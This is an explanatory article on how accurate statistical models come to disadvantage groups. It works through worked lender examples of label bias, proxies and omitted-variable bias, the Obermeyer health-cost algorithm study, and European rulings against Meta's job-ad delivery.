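# How Accurate Learning Algorithms Come to Discriminate: Targets, Proxies, Omitted Variables, Ties and Fairness Constraints

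## Why a model that only predicts well can disadvantage a group

Algorithmic discrimination is unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal results between them, that arises when an organisation uses a statistical model to make decisions about people. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, insurers to set premiums, and employers to sort applications. The people who build these models usually aim only for accurate prediction. But an accurate model can still produce large differences in how groups fare, even when nobody involved is prejudiced and the model never receives anyone's race or sex.

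### How a model learns to predict

Most of these models come from supervised learning, which builds a prediction rule from past cases whose outcomes are known. A lender, for example, has records of old loans. For each borrower, the records contain features, written X, such as income or existing debt, and a target, written Y, the recorded outcome the lender wants to predict. Y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. A learning algorithm searches through possible rules for turning X into a number, the score, and keeps the rule that does best on an objective function, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. A common choice is average squared error, which is the squared difference between score and outcome, averaged over all borrowers.

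The lender then scores new applicants and refuses those who score above a threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains that the right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If both kinds cost the same, the threshold is one half. If the lender earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 4,000 on a defaulted one, the threshold is a default probability of 0.2, where it breaks even because 0.2 × 4,000 equals 0.8 × 1,000. The chapter also points out that this method assumes the decision does not change the outcome, which is often false. For example, a prediction that a student will drop out may lead to help that keeps the student enrolled.

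### How group differences pass into the scores

Squared error has a property on which much of the subject rests. Take all the applicants who share the same features x, and suppose the model must give them a single score c. Their average squared error is the average of (Y − c)², and its derivative with respect to c is 2(c − average Y), which is zero only when c equals their average outcome. If three in ten of them default, a score of 0.3 gives an average squared error of 0.21, and a score of 0.2 gives 0.22. Doing this for every x yields the best possible rule:

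r(x) = E[Y | X = x]

A person's ideal score is the average outcome among people with the same features. Real algorithms are designed to estimate this average, but they only approximate it because no dataset covers every combination of features.

Now let S stand for a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. US law, for instance, protects race, sex, religion and disability status. S appears nowhere in the formula for r(x). But the average score in a group is the average of r(x) weighted by how common each x is in that group:

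E[r(X) | S = s] = Σ r(x) · P(X = x | S = s)

If the features that predict default are more common in one group, the model will give that group higher risk scores on the whole, even if no one intends to disadvantage it.

In an invented example, 10% of applicants with low debt default, and 30% of those with high debt do. These rates are the same in both groups, which differ only in that high debt is more common in group B. The lender uses the threshold of 0.2, so it accepts everyone with low debt and refuses everyone with high debt, and therefore refuses a larger share of group B.

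| Out of 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt (score 0.1, accepted) | 80 | 40 |
| High debt (score 0.3, refused) | 20 | 60 |
| Would default | 14 | 22 |
| Would repay | 86 | 78 |
| Would repay but refused | 14 | 42 |

The groups differ by 8 percentage points in actual default risk but by 40 in acceptance. The threshold falls between the two scores, so the lender accepts applicants with one score and refuses those with the other, even though their risks differ only modestly. Most of the burden falls on people who would have repaid, of whom the lender refuses 16% in group A and 54% in group B. More data of the same kind would not help, because the scores are already the best possible predictions from debt.

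### The basic measures and legal terms

The selection-rate gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable decision, here 80% minus 40%, or 40 percentage points. The calculation does not include who would have repaid.

Scores are calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. The lender's scores are calibrated only because applicants with the same debt default at the same rate in both groups. Suppose instead that low-debt applicants default at 7.5% in group A and 15% in group B. Then 6 of A's 80 low-debt applicants default and 6 of B's 40, or 12 in 120 overall, so the best score from debt alone is still 0.1 and the lender's decisions don't change. But the scores are no longer calibrated, because they overstate the risk of low-debt applicants in A and understate it in B.

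Disparate treatment is the US legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as a lender would if it set a stricter threshold for group B. The European term is direct discrimination. Disparate impact is the US term for a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without adequate justification. Its European counterpart is indirect discrimination, which EU Directive 2000/43/EC describes, for racial and ethnic origin, as a particular disadvantage resulting from an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that lacks a legitimate aim or uses inappropriate or unnecessary means. The debt rule is neutral on its face, so a complaint against it would probably have to allege disparate impact or indirect discrimination.

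### Three claims that people run together

Critics and defenders of a model often misunderstand each other because they confuse three claims, none of which implies another: that its scores differ by group, that it is inaccurate, and that it discriminates.

In the debt case, the scores differ by group and the model is as accurate as its features allow. By contrast, a lender that accepted 60% of each group by lottery would have no selection-rate gap and no predictive skill. A formula that isn't learned from data can also be inaccurate in a way that disadvantages a group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of body mass index, which tends to overstate health risk for taller people because of how it scales with height. High accuracy alone is also weak evidence that a model is useful. A rule that predicts no fatal traffic accident for anyone will almost always be right, but it can't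 identify who is at risk.

Calling a model discriminatory means applying a standard that has to come from outside the statistics. Calders and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Why Unbiased Computational Processes Can Lead to Discriminative Decision Procedures*, proposed that a model discriminates if it gives different predictions to two people who differ only in the protected attribute and perhaps in characteristics irrelevant to the decision. The definition includes irrelevant characteristics so that a lender can't excuse turning a woman down by saying it did so because she wore a skirt. The debt rule passes this test because two applicants with equal debt always get the same score. Under a disparate-impact standard, a 40-point gap would at least require a justification.

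It can be hard to decide whether a feature is "irrelevant". A home address, for example, carries information about both ethnicity and the value of the property that secures a mortgage. Barocas (2019) observed in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious way to determine how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected attribute to be worrying, or how relevant it must be to excuse the correlation. Hinsch (2026) argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* for separating the procedural fairness of a computation from questions of distributive justice. That seems right in the debt case, since one can find nothing wrong with how the lender scores people and still object to how unevenly the debt is spread across society.

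### Economists, computer scientists and lawyers on unintended discrimination

Economists had the core of the argument half a century ago. Gary Becker's theory of 1957 had explained discrimination by taste: some employers dislike hiring black workers and will pay to avoid it. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, described an employer with no such distaste who discriminates all the same, much as a traveller in a strange town might make it a rule to avoid the hotel restaurant without looking at the menu. The employer sees a test score, which equals the applicant's true qualification plus random error, and believes that the groups differ in average qualification. If qualification varies equally within each group, the least-squares prediction is a weighted average:

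predicted qualification = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average

Here w is the variance of true qualification within a group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test error. If the two variances are equal, w is one half. If the group averages are also ten points apart, two applicants from different groups with the same test score receive predictions five points apart. If the test is perfect, w is 1 and the group average doesn't affect the prediction. So the employer relies more on race or sex when information about the individual is poorer.

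Phelps also showed that the effect can reverse. If qualification varies more among black applicants, the employer gives their test scores more weight, and above some high score predicts that they will outperform white applicants with the same score. The model doesn't require the employer's beliefs to be correct. They might come from experience with earlier hires or from prevailing assumptions about who grows up disadvantaged. Phelps wrote that "discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical," though he did not claim to know how much real discrimination was of this kind.

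Kenneth Arrow developed the statistical theory independently, as Phelps acknowledged. Arrow (1971), in *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, also modelled an employer who weighs wages against the proportion of white workers in the firm. This model correctly predicted segregation but wrongly predicted equal wages. In Arrow's 1973 statistical account, unlike Phelps's, the group difference comes from employers' expectations. Employers who expect one group to be less skilled offer its members less, so those members gain little from training and train less, which confirms the expectation. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, a survey by Onuchic (2022), classes this as an inefficient coordination failure. A model fitted to data from such a labour market could be perfectly accurate and would help to keep that market as it was.

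Economists who call discrimination statistically rational are often accused of excusing it. In a survey, Onuchic concedes that some theories can make discrimination seem unfortunate but efficient, but replies that many do not, partly because employers choose how they learn about workers. The survey includes a result from Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici that shows why this choice matters. Early differences in treatment correct themselves over time if employers learn by observing workers' successes, but keep growing if employers learn by observing failures. In the second case, workers who began almost equal can expect very different careers.

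In Phelps's model, an employer must know an applicant's race to use it. Phelps mentions the Boston Symphony Orchestra, which auditioned players behind a screen. The screen is a complete remedy if the only other information is the music. Hiding race in a lender's database may be less effective, because the other features may reveal much of the same information. Calders and Žliobaitė brought this problem to computer science by describing how a learning process that aims only for accuracy can still produce discriminatory decisions when the data are faulty.

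One fault is in the labels. If employers used to deny women senior posts, a program that learns from past placements which jobs suit whom will pick up the pattern. Another is in the sample. Police who stop young drivers routinely, and drivers over 40 only on strong suspicion, will collect records from which an algorithm could conclude that middle-aged women are unusually prone to drink-driving. The remaining fault is missing information, and here Calders and Žliobaitė invented eight customers of a car insurer. All three high-risk customers drive aggressively, but the insurer cannot see driving style. It can see that two of the four men are high-risk and one of the four women. On gender alone the best score is therefore 0.5 for every man and 0.25 for every woman, and a calm man of 65 looks twice as risky as an aggressive woman of 18 who really is a high risk. (They call gender a "proxy" for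 driving style. Later writers on algorithms more often use the word in the other direction, for a feature that stands in for a protected attribute.)

In another table invented by Calders and Žliobaitė, a bank has accepted every European applicant and refused every Asian one, and the two groups live in different postal codes. Even without the ethnicity column, an algorithm can recover every past decision from the postal code. They stress that all their cases are fictitious, so their chapter shows how this can happen, but not how often it does.

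Lawyers took up the question with *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016). The paper added a possibility that is harder to deal with than bad data. An algorithm may find regularities that are useful for prediction and are "really just preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality". Cleaning the records does not remove these patterns, because the records are right. The paper also argued that US employment law was badly placed to respond. Such discrimination is almost always unintended, so there is seldom an intent to prove, and an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it predicts job performance, which is what the algorithm's designers built it to do.

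### A loan example

One artificial lender is enough to make these problems exact. It serves two groups of equal size, S = 0 and S = 1. Its only feature is a debt measure X, which averages 1 in the group S = 0 and 2 in the group S = 1, with a variance of 1 within each. The target Y is now an index of default risk, higher being worse, and in truth it follows

Y = 2X + 3S + noise

where the noise averages zero and has no connection with debt or group. Each unit of debt adds 2 to anyone's risk. The 3 does not mean that belonging to a group causes default. It stands for causes that the lender has not recorded and that differ between the groups, such as family wealth to fall back on in a bad month. Average risk is thus 2 in one group and 7 in the other, and of the difference of 5, debt accounts for 2 and the unrecorded causes for 3. If the lender withholds S, the algorithm will load part of that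 3 onto debt, a distortion called omitted-variable bias, whose size depends on how closely debt and group go together.

People who build or judge such a model face the same decisions in roughly the same order. The lender first chooses the target, because its faults affect every later step, and then decides what to do with the protected attribute. Next it looks for proxies among the remaining features and measures the disparity with suitable comparisons. Several models will often predict about equally well, so the lender has to choose among them. If none has an acceptable disparity, it may impose a fairness constraint, a condition that the predictions or errors must meet across groups. Finally, it checks the result against discrimination law, which also bears on most of the earlier choices.

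## Choosing what the model predicts

A model can only learn from outcomes that someone recorded, and the record is often not quite what the organisation cares about. A lender wants to know who will fail to repay, but its database may only show which accounts its staff sent to a debt collector. If branch managers lose patience sooner with late payers from one group, the database overstates that group's risk. This is label bias: a difference between the recorded target, also called the label, and the outcome of real interest that varies with the protected attribute. (Selective labels are a separate problem, in which the outcomes of people the lender refused are missing altogether.)

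### How the bias enters the score

So far Y has stood for both the recorded outcome and the real one. From here on, Y is the real outcome and L is the record. In the simplest case the record overstates risk by a fixed amount b for everyone in the group S = 1 and is right for everyone else:

L = Y + bS

An algorithm that minimises squared error on L estimates the average of L among people with the same features. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and because S is either 1 or 0, its average is simply the share of those people who belong to the group S = 1. So the best predictor is

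E[L | X] = E[Y | X] + b · P(S = 1 | X)

The first term is the score the lender wanted. The second is an error that grows the more strongly a person's features suggest they belong to the group, even though the algorithm never receives S.

For example, real risk for the artificial lender introduced earlier follows Y = 2X + 3S + noise, where X is debt. If b is 2, the records follow L = 2X + 5S + noise. Suppose also that debt follows a bell curve in each group, centred on 1 when S = 0 and on 2 when S = 1. Bayes' rule then gives P(S = 1 | X = x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − 1.5)).

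| Debt | Share belonging to S = 1 | Score if trained on Y | Score if trained on L | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 8.45 | 10.09 | 1.64 |

The error in a person's score depends on their features rather than their group. A member of S = 0 with a debt of 3 also gets a score that is 1.64 too high, although nobody exaggerated that group's records. A member of S = 1 with no debt avoids most of the error.

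A short calculation gives the effect on the groups as a whole. Label bias widens the difference between their average scores by

b · Var(P(S = 1 | X)) / Var(S)

The fraction is the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain. It is 0 if the features carry no information about the group, in which case everyone's score shifts by the same amount and nobody's rank changes. It is 1 if the features identify the group exactly. Debt alone explains about 20% of the variation, so the difference in average scores includes about 0.41 points of the 2-point bias. If a lender adds postcodes and shopping habits, the difference will include more of the bias.

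Real label bias is rarely this simple, because it can be negative and can vary with the features. In general, the error is E[L − Y | X], the average difference between the recorded label L and the true value Y for people with features X.

### Why a test of accuracy does not reveal it

Developers usually test a model on cases held back from training, but this can't reveal the bias because those cases carry the same faulty labels. The biased score is by construction the best possible prediction of those labels. If the artificial lender replaced it with the correct score, the average squared error would rise by b² · E[P(S = 1 | X)²], or about 1.2, when measured against L, and fall by the same amount when measured against Y. A developer who can see only L will therefore choose the worse model, and collecting more records of the same kind will only make the developer more confident in that choice.

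Testing each group separately can be even more misleading. Members of S = 1 with a debt of 3 have an average recorded risk of 11, an average real risk of 9, and a score of 10.09. An auditor with access to the records would conclude that the model underestimates this group's risk by 0.91, when it actually overestimates it by 1.09. A fairness constraint that equalises errors measured against L has the same defect.

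The records show only the sum of the real difference (3) and the bias (2). Any other pair of numbers that adds up to 5 would fit the records equally well. To learn b, the lender needs information about Y from another source.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known real case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial risk score that health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers can seldom study how such products work, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the objective function and data on the patients' later health.

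The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications, age, sex and detailed costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

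Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients.

Yet the score was good at its official task of predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the costs were also close in the top 5%. One could have called the algorithm unbiased by the usual check of calibration. But the relation between cost and need differs between the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients, which corresponds to a negative b. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons,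 such as difficulty with transport or time off work, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients, but their data do not distinguish between them.

The costs probably matched so well, even though the model did not know anyone's race, because past costs were among the features. A Black patient with the same past costs as a White patient tends to be sicker, which raises next year's expected cost, but also tends to receive less care for the same illness, which lowers it. If the two effects roughly cancel, checking the predictions against actual costs will reveal no problem.

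To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models without race as an input, changing only the outcome each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
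| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model best predicts the label it was trained on, but none does very badly on the others. The Black share of the group, however, nearly doubles from one model to another. A developer who looked only at predictive performance might have thought the choice of label was minor.

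The larger figure in the paper's abstract, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, not from a new label. The simulation replaces healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin are equally ill. It uses the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance, so it is a better measure of the size of the problem than of what a remedy would achieve.

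Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering almost 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced cost as the prediction target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the features and the training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

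The better label, a count of chronic conditions, may still understate Black patients' illness. A condition enters the records only once a doctor diagnoses it, and the Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94). The true gap may therefore be wider than the published one. The study also did not test the programme's assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from it.

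### When more features make the prediction worse

Developers often give an algorithm every feature they have, on the theory that useful ones will improve the prediction and useless ones will do no harm. This holds for the recorded label but can fail for the real outcome. When L = Y + bS, the average squared error of the best predictor of L, measured against Y, is

E[Var(Y | X)] + b² · E[P(S = 1 | X)²]

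A new feature can only add information. Any information it adds about the real outcome lowers the first term, and any it adds about the group raises the second. The size of b determines which effect is larger.

Suppose the artificial lender adds a postcode that happens to identify the group exactly. The first term falls by 1.79, because the postcode stands in for the unrecorded causes behind the real difference of 3. If b is 2, the second term rises by only 0.80, so the prediction of real risk improves overall. If b were 4, the second term would rise by 3.18 and the prediction would get worse. The two changes cancel at b = 3, where the bias is as large as the real difference that the postcode captures. Even with b at 2, the postcode raises the difference between the groups' average scores from about 3 to 7, when the real difference in risk is 5, so a change that improves overall accuracy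 can also exaggerate the difference between groups.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved a more general result that doesn't require the bias to depend on a protected attribute. Suppose a feature is added to a model and the resulting prediction is linear in that feature. If, among people who are alike in the other features, the new feature is positively correlated with the recorded label but negatively correlated with the real outcome, or the reverse, then leaving it out gives a better prediction of the real outcome. Leaving a feature out can also improve the prediction when this condition isn't met, as with the postcode when b is 4.

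Their main example is a judge deciding whether to detain someone after an arrest. The judge wants to know whether the person will commit another crime, but the records show only whether the police arrested the person again. Take two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Offences there lead to arrest more often, so this person has probably committed fewer. If neighbourhood has little influence on behaviour, this person is also less likely to offend in future. But heavier policing makes this person more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better but rank these two people in the wrong order for their risk of committing a crime.

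Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and the number of past arrests, and another added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Real offending is unobservable, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without location predicted crime better whenever people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. The model with location did better when those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Whether to include location therefore depends on which assumption is right, and the data cannot settle that.

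Health care allows a firmer test because the hospital data include later illness as well as cost. Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic version of the data to protect patients' privacy, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used it to train two models to predict cost. One model used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographics such as race, sex and age. At every programme size tested, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and more Black patients. Dropping features helped both goals even though the model still predicted cost rather than illness.

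These problems arise only when the features can predict the error in the label. If the label is merely noisy, meaning that its error is independent of all the features, the error adds the same constant to every score, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra features then do no harm.

### Job advertisements and clicks

Unlike a lender with label bias, which records the wrong outcome, an advertising platform may record exactly what it wants, clicks, and accurately show job ads to the people most likely to click. The resulting distribution of ads can still be one that nobody would have chosen as an employment policy.

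Whenever a user opens a page, advertisers compete for the space, and the platform estimates how likely the user is to respond to each advertisement. Suppose an employer pays 1 euro per click, and 2% of men but 1.8% of women click on its advertisement for electricians. Showing it to a man is then worth 2 cents, and showing it to a woman 1.8 cents. If rival advertisers offer 1.9 cents for either, only men will see it. Real auctions are more complicated, but there too a small difference in expected clicks can decide who sees an advertisement. Prices can have the same effect even when men and women are equally interested. If both click 2% of the time but a cosmetics company offers 2.1 cents to reach women, again only men will see the job advertisement.

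Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found the price effect in a field test of an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertisement was explicitly gender-neutral, but an algorithm seeking the most views per dollar showed it to fewer women than men, because advertisers value young women highly as an audience, which makes them more expensive to reach.

In the same year, *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), by Ali and colleagues, demonstrated skewed ad delivery on Facebook and traced it to market effects and to the platform's predictions of how "relevant" an ad would be to different groups. The advertiser's budget and the ad's content each contributed significantly to the skew, even when the advertiser targeted a broad audience. An employer that wants to reach everyone can therefore miss most women or most men without knowing it.

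The campaign organisation Global Witness later tested this in Europe. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the test in an interview for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral images and wording, and paid Facebook to show them. After about a week, it found that Facebook had shown the advertisements for electricians and mechanics mostly to men, and those for teachers and hairdressers mostly to women. Tests in the Netherlands and France gave similar results.

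On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had engaged in indirect discrimination. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports that the Institute objected to the algorithm reinforcing stereotypes by mainly showing women ads for "typically female professions". According to a summary by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, the Institute held that research by Global Witness was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. It also held that Meta had a duty to monitor how far its algorithm produced stereotyping and to neutralise the effect.

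France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, likewise found indirect discrimination on 10 October 2025. It gave Meta three months to fix the problem, Anadolu Ajansı reported. Meta rejected the finding, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). In the Dutch case, Meta had argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Global Witness had also found that some age groups saw the advertisements more than others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

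Global Witness quotes a Facebook spokesperson as saying that the system tries to show people the advertisements "they will be most interested in". If fewer women click on advertisements for mechanics, showing them fewer spares them some irrelevant ones. Bannor replies that a user's profile does not establish whether that person is suited or qualified for the job. Relying on averages also means that a woman who would make a good mechanic may never learn of the vacancy because of how other women behave, and she cannot click on an advertisement that the platform doesn't show her.

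Limits on advertisers do not solve this problem. After settling lawsuits in the United States, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode, and later extended the change to Canada and the EU. But according to Bannor, Meta acknowledged at the Dutch hearing that its own algorithm used age, sex, interests and location to decide who saw which advertisements. Someone therefore has to examine the platform's objective as well as the advertiser's choices.

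### A procedure for choosing the label

The first step is to write down the outcome that matters before looking at what the database contains. For the lender this might be the money it loses on a loan, and for the hospital the benefit a patient would get from extra care. Occasionally the convenient record is the right target. Future cost, for example, would be defensible if the care programme existed only to reduce spending. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the purpose, but point out that such programmes do not reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises.

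Next, the builder lists how the record could differ from that outcome, and for which people. It helps to trace each entry to the people whose decisions produced it. An arrest requires a police officer to be present, and the study by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cites research from Seattle finding that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. A performance rating depends on a supervisor's opinion, and a medical bill depends on the patient getting to a clinic.

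Sometimes a second source makes it possible to measure the departure. Researchers have used mobile phone movements to estimate who was speeding and compared the result with who received tickets. The lender could pick a few hundred accounts at random from each group, have someone review the full files, and calculate the average of L − Y in each group. The difference between the two averages estimates b. Such a sample may be too small to train a model on, but it can still show which label or set of features works best. The comparison requires knowing who belongs to which group, even if the model never uses that information.

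The builder can then train one model per candidate label using the same features, and test each model on all the labels, as in the hospital experiment. If the models perform about equally well but select very different people, the choice of label deserves more attention than further tuning.

A sensitivity test comes last, and it matters most when nobody can measure b. The lender assumes a value for b, subtracts b · P(S = 1 | X) from each score, and checks which decisions change. The table shows this test for the artificial lender, which refuses anyone whose corrected risk score is above 5.

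| Assumed b | Refuses debt above | Refused in S = 0 | Refused in S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 36% | 74% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 1.68 | 25% | 62% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 18% | 54% |

Replacing the lender's implicit assumption of 0 with the true value of 2 would change the decision for about 12 in every 100 applicants in each group. The selection-rate gap would stay at about 38 percentage points, so a lender that watched only the gap would conclude that the label was harmless. Because debt is the only feature, the correction moves the cut-off without changing anyone's rank. With several features, it would usually change the ranking too, and would then matter even to an organisation with a fixed number of places.

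### The objection that every label is imperfect

A sceptical builder might answer that no label is perfect, so the honest choice is to predict something measurable. Cost is recorded in accounts that anyone can check, whereas somebody has to define "need". A builder who is free to choose that definition, or a value for b, can steer the results towards whatever seems politically or commercially desirable.

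This view has some merit, especially in criminal justice. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues concede that the choice of features often rests on assumptions nobody can verify. Two careful analysts with the same arrest records could make different assumptions about unrecorded crime and so recommend different models.

But the objection is weaker than it seems. In the hospital case, the same records also contained emergency visits and chronic conditions, which could have been used instead of cost. Some imperfect labels are also worse than others, because mistakes that follow group membership can distort the ranking of the best predictions, while random mistakes leave it unchanged. And using the raw record still assumes a value for b. That value is zero, which in the hospital data was wrong by $1,801 a year. A builder who worries about arbitrary corrections can publish the results for a range of values,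 as in the lender's table, to show how much the choice matters. If the decisions barely change across the plausible range, the measurable label is good enough, but if they change a lot, the organisation needs better information about the real outcome before it relies on the model.

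## Deciding whether to remove the protected attribute

Once the lender has chosen a target, it has to decide what information about S the model may use. Most organisations allow none. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) surveyed eight tools that US police forces, courts and parole boards use to predict crime, reoffending or missed court dates, and found that all eight leave out race. The tools are much less consistent in how they treat features that correlate with race. Six also leave out education, employment or both, but all eight use some record of past crime, which tends to correlate with race too.

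Deleting the race column ensures that two people who differ only in race get the same score. But it also changes the weights on the remaining features, and a standard formula from econometrics gives the exact change.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose the outcome follows

Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂S + noise

where the noise is unrelated to X and S. Linear regression, which finds the weighted sum with the smallest average squared error, recovers β₁ and β₂ if it receives both X and S. To see what it does without S, split S into a part that X predicts and a remainder v:

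S = α₀ + αX + v, where α = Cov(X, S) / Var(X)

This choice of α makes v uncorrelated with X. Substituting for S in the first equation gives

Y = (β₀ + β₂α₀) + (β₁ + β₂α)X + (noise + β₂v)

Nothing in the last bracket is correlated with X, so this is the line that regression finds when S is missing. The weight on X has changed from β₁ to β₁ + β₂α. The added term, β₂α, is the omitted-variable bias, which Yang and Dobbie call a proxy effect. It is zero only if S adds nothing to the prediction once X is known (β₂ = 0) or if X and S are uncorrelated (α = 0). The result is pure algebra and holds whether or not X or S causes Y. (It also applies to an auditor who leaves out a relevant variable when measuring a disparity.)

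For the artificial lender, Y = 2X + 3S + noise, so β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 3. Half the applicants belong to each group, which makes the variance of S 0.25. Average debt differs by 1 between the groups, so the covariance of debt and group is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The variance of debt is 1 within the groups plus 0.25 between them, or 1.25. Without S, the weight on debt is therefore

2 + 3 × (0.25 / 1.25) = 2.6

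Besides using S or deleting it, the lender can train the model with S, so that the weight on debt stays at 2, and then enter the average value of S, 0.5, for every applicant.

| Treatment of S | Score | Average score, S = 0 | Average score, S = 1 | Gap | Squared error above noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used throughout | 2X + 3S | 2.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Deleted | 2.6X + 0.6 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
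| Used in training, then averaged | 2X + 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 |

Deleting S cuts the gap from 5 to 2.6. The difference in debt accounts for 2 of the remaining gap, and the extra weight the model gives debt as a sign of group membership accounts for the other 0.6. This extra weight disadvantages anyone with a lot of debt, whatever their group. An applicant with a debt of 3 scores 8.4 under the second model and 7.5 under the third, while an applicant with no debt scores 0.6 under the second and 1.5 under the third.

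The last column explains why an algorithm that never sees S ends up at 2.6. If it puts a weight w on debt and chooses the best constant to go with it, the squared error above the noise is

2.25 − 1.5(w − 2) + 1.25(w − 2)²

At w = 2 this expression is falling, so a slightly larger weight predicts better. It reaches its minimum of 1.8 at w = 2.6. Once the lender withholds S, minimising error leads to the weight that includes the proxy effect, and a developer who compared the second and third models on held-out data would choose the second.

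The extra weight on debt can change applicants' ranks when the model has other features, though not when debt is the only one. Suppose each missed payment adds 2.3 to risk and is unrelated to debt or group. One applicant has a debt of 3 and no missed payments, and another has a debt of 2 and one missed payment. With a weight of 2 on debt, they score 6 and 6.3 before the constant, so the second is the greater risk. With a weight of 2.6, they score 7.8 and 7.5, so the order reverses, even if both applicants belong to the same group.

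### Many weak signals

Linear regression can only express the group effect as a straight line in debt. A more flexible learner, such as a neural network, can come closer to the best possible score, which for this lender is

E[Y | X] = 2X + 3 · P(S = 1 | X)

The second term is the full group effect multiplied by the probability that the applicant belongs to the group. If the features identify the group, the model has recovered S. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. The other columns still contain the information in the deleted one, often spread across so many of them that no single column reveals much.

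To see how quickly it builds up, suppose the lender adds signals from applicants' shopping habits. None is related to default once debt and group are known. Each is normally distributed, with a mean half a standard deviation higher in the group S = 1, and within a group the signals are unrelated to debt and to each other. Using one signal alone, the lender could guess an applicant's group correctly about 60% of the time. The table gives the results of linear regression without S.

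| Extra signals | Group guessed correctly from all features | Weight on each signal | Gap in average score | Squared error above noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | – | 2.6 | 1.80 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.19 | 3.5 | 1.13 |
| 60 | 98% | 0.08 | 4.4 | 0.45 |
| 140 | 99.9% | 0.04 | 4.7 | 0.23 |

The gap equals 2 + 3R², where R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain. If the model used S directly, the gap would be 5. With 140 signals, the gap is close to 5 even without S, so deleting S has almost no effect. Each signal has a tiny weight, so someone looking for one suspicious feature would probably not find one. Tests for individual proxies have to deal with this problem.

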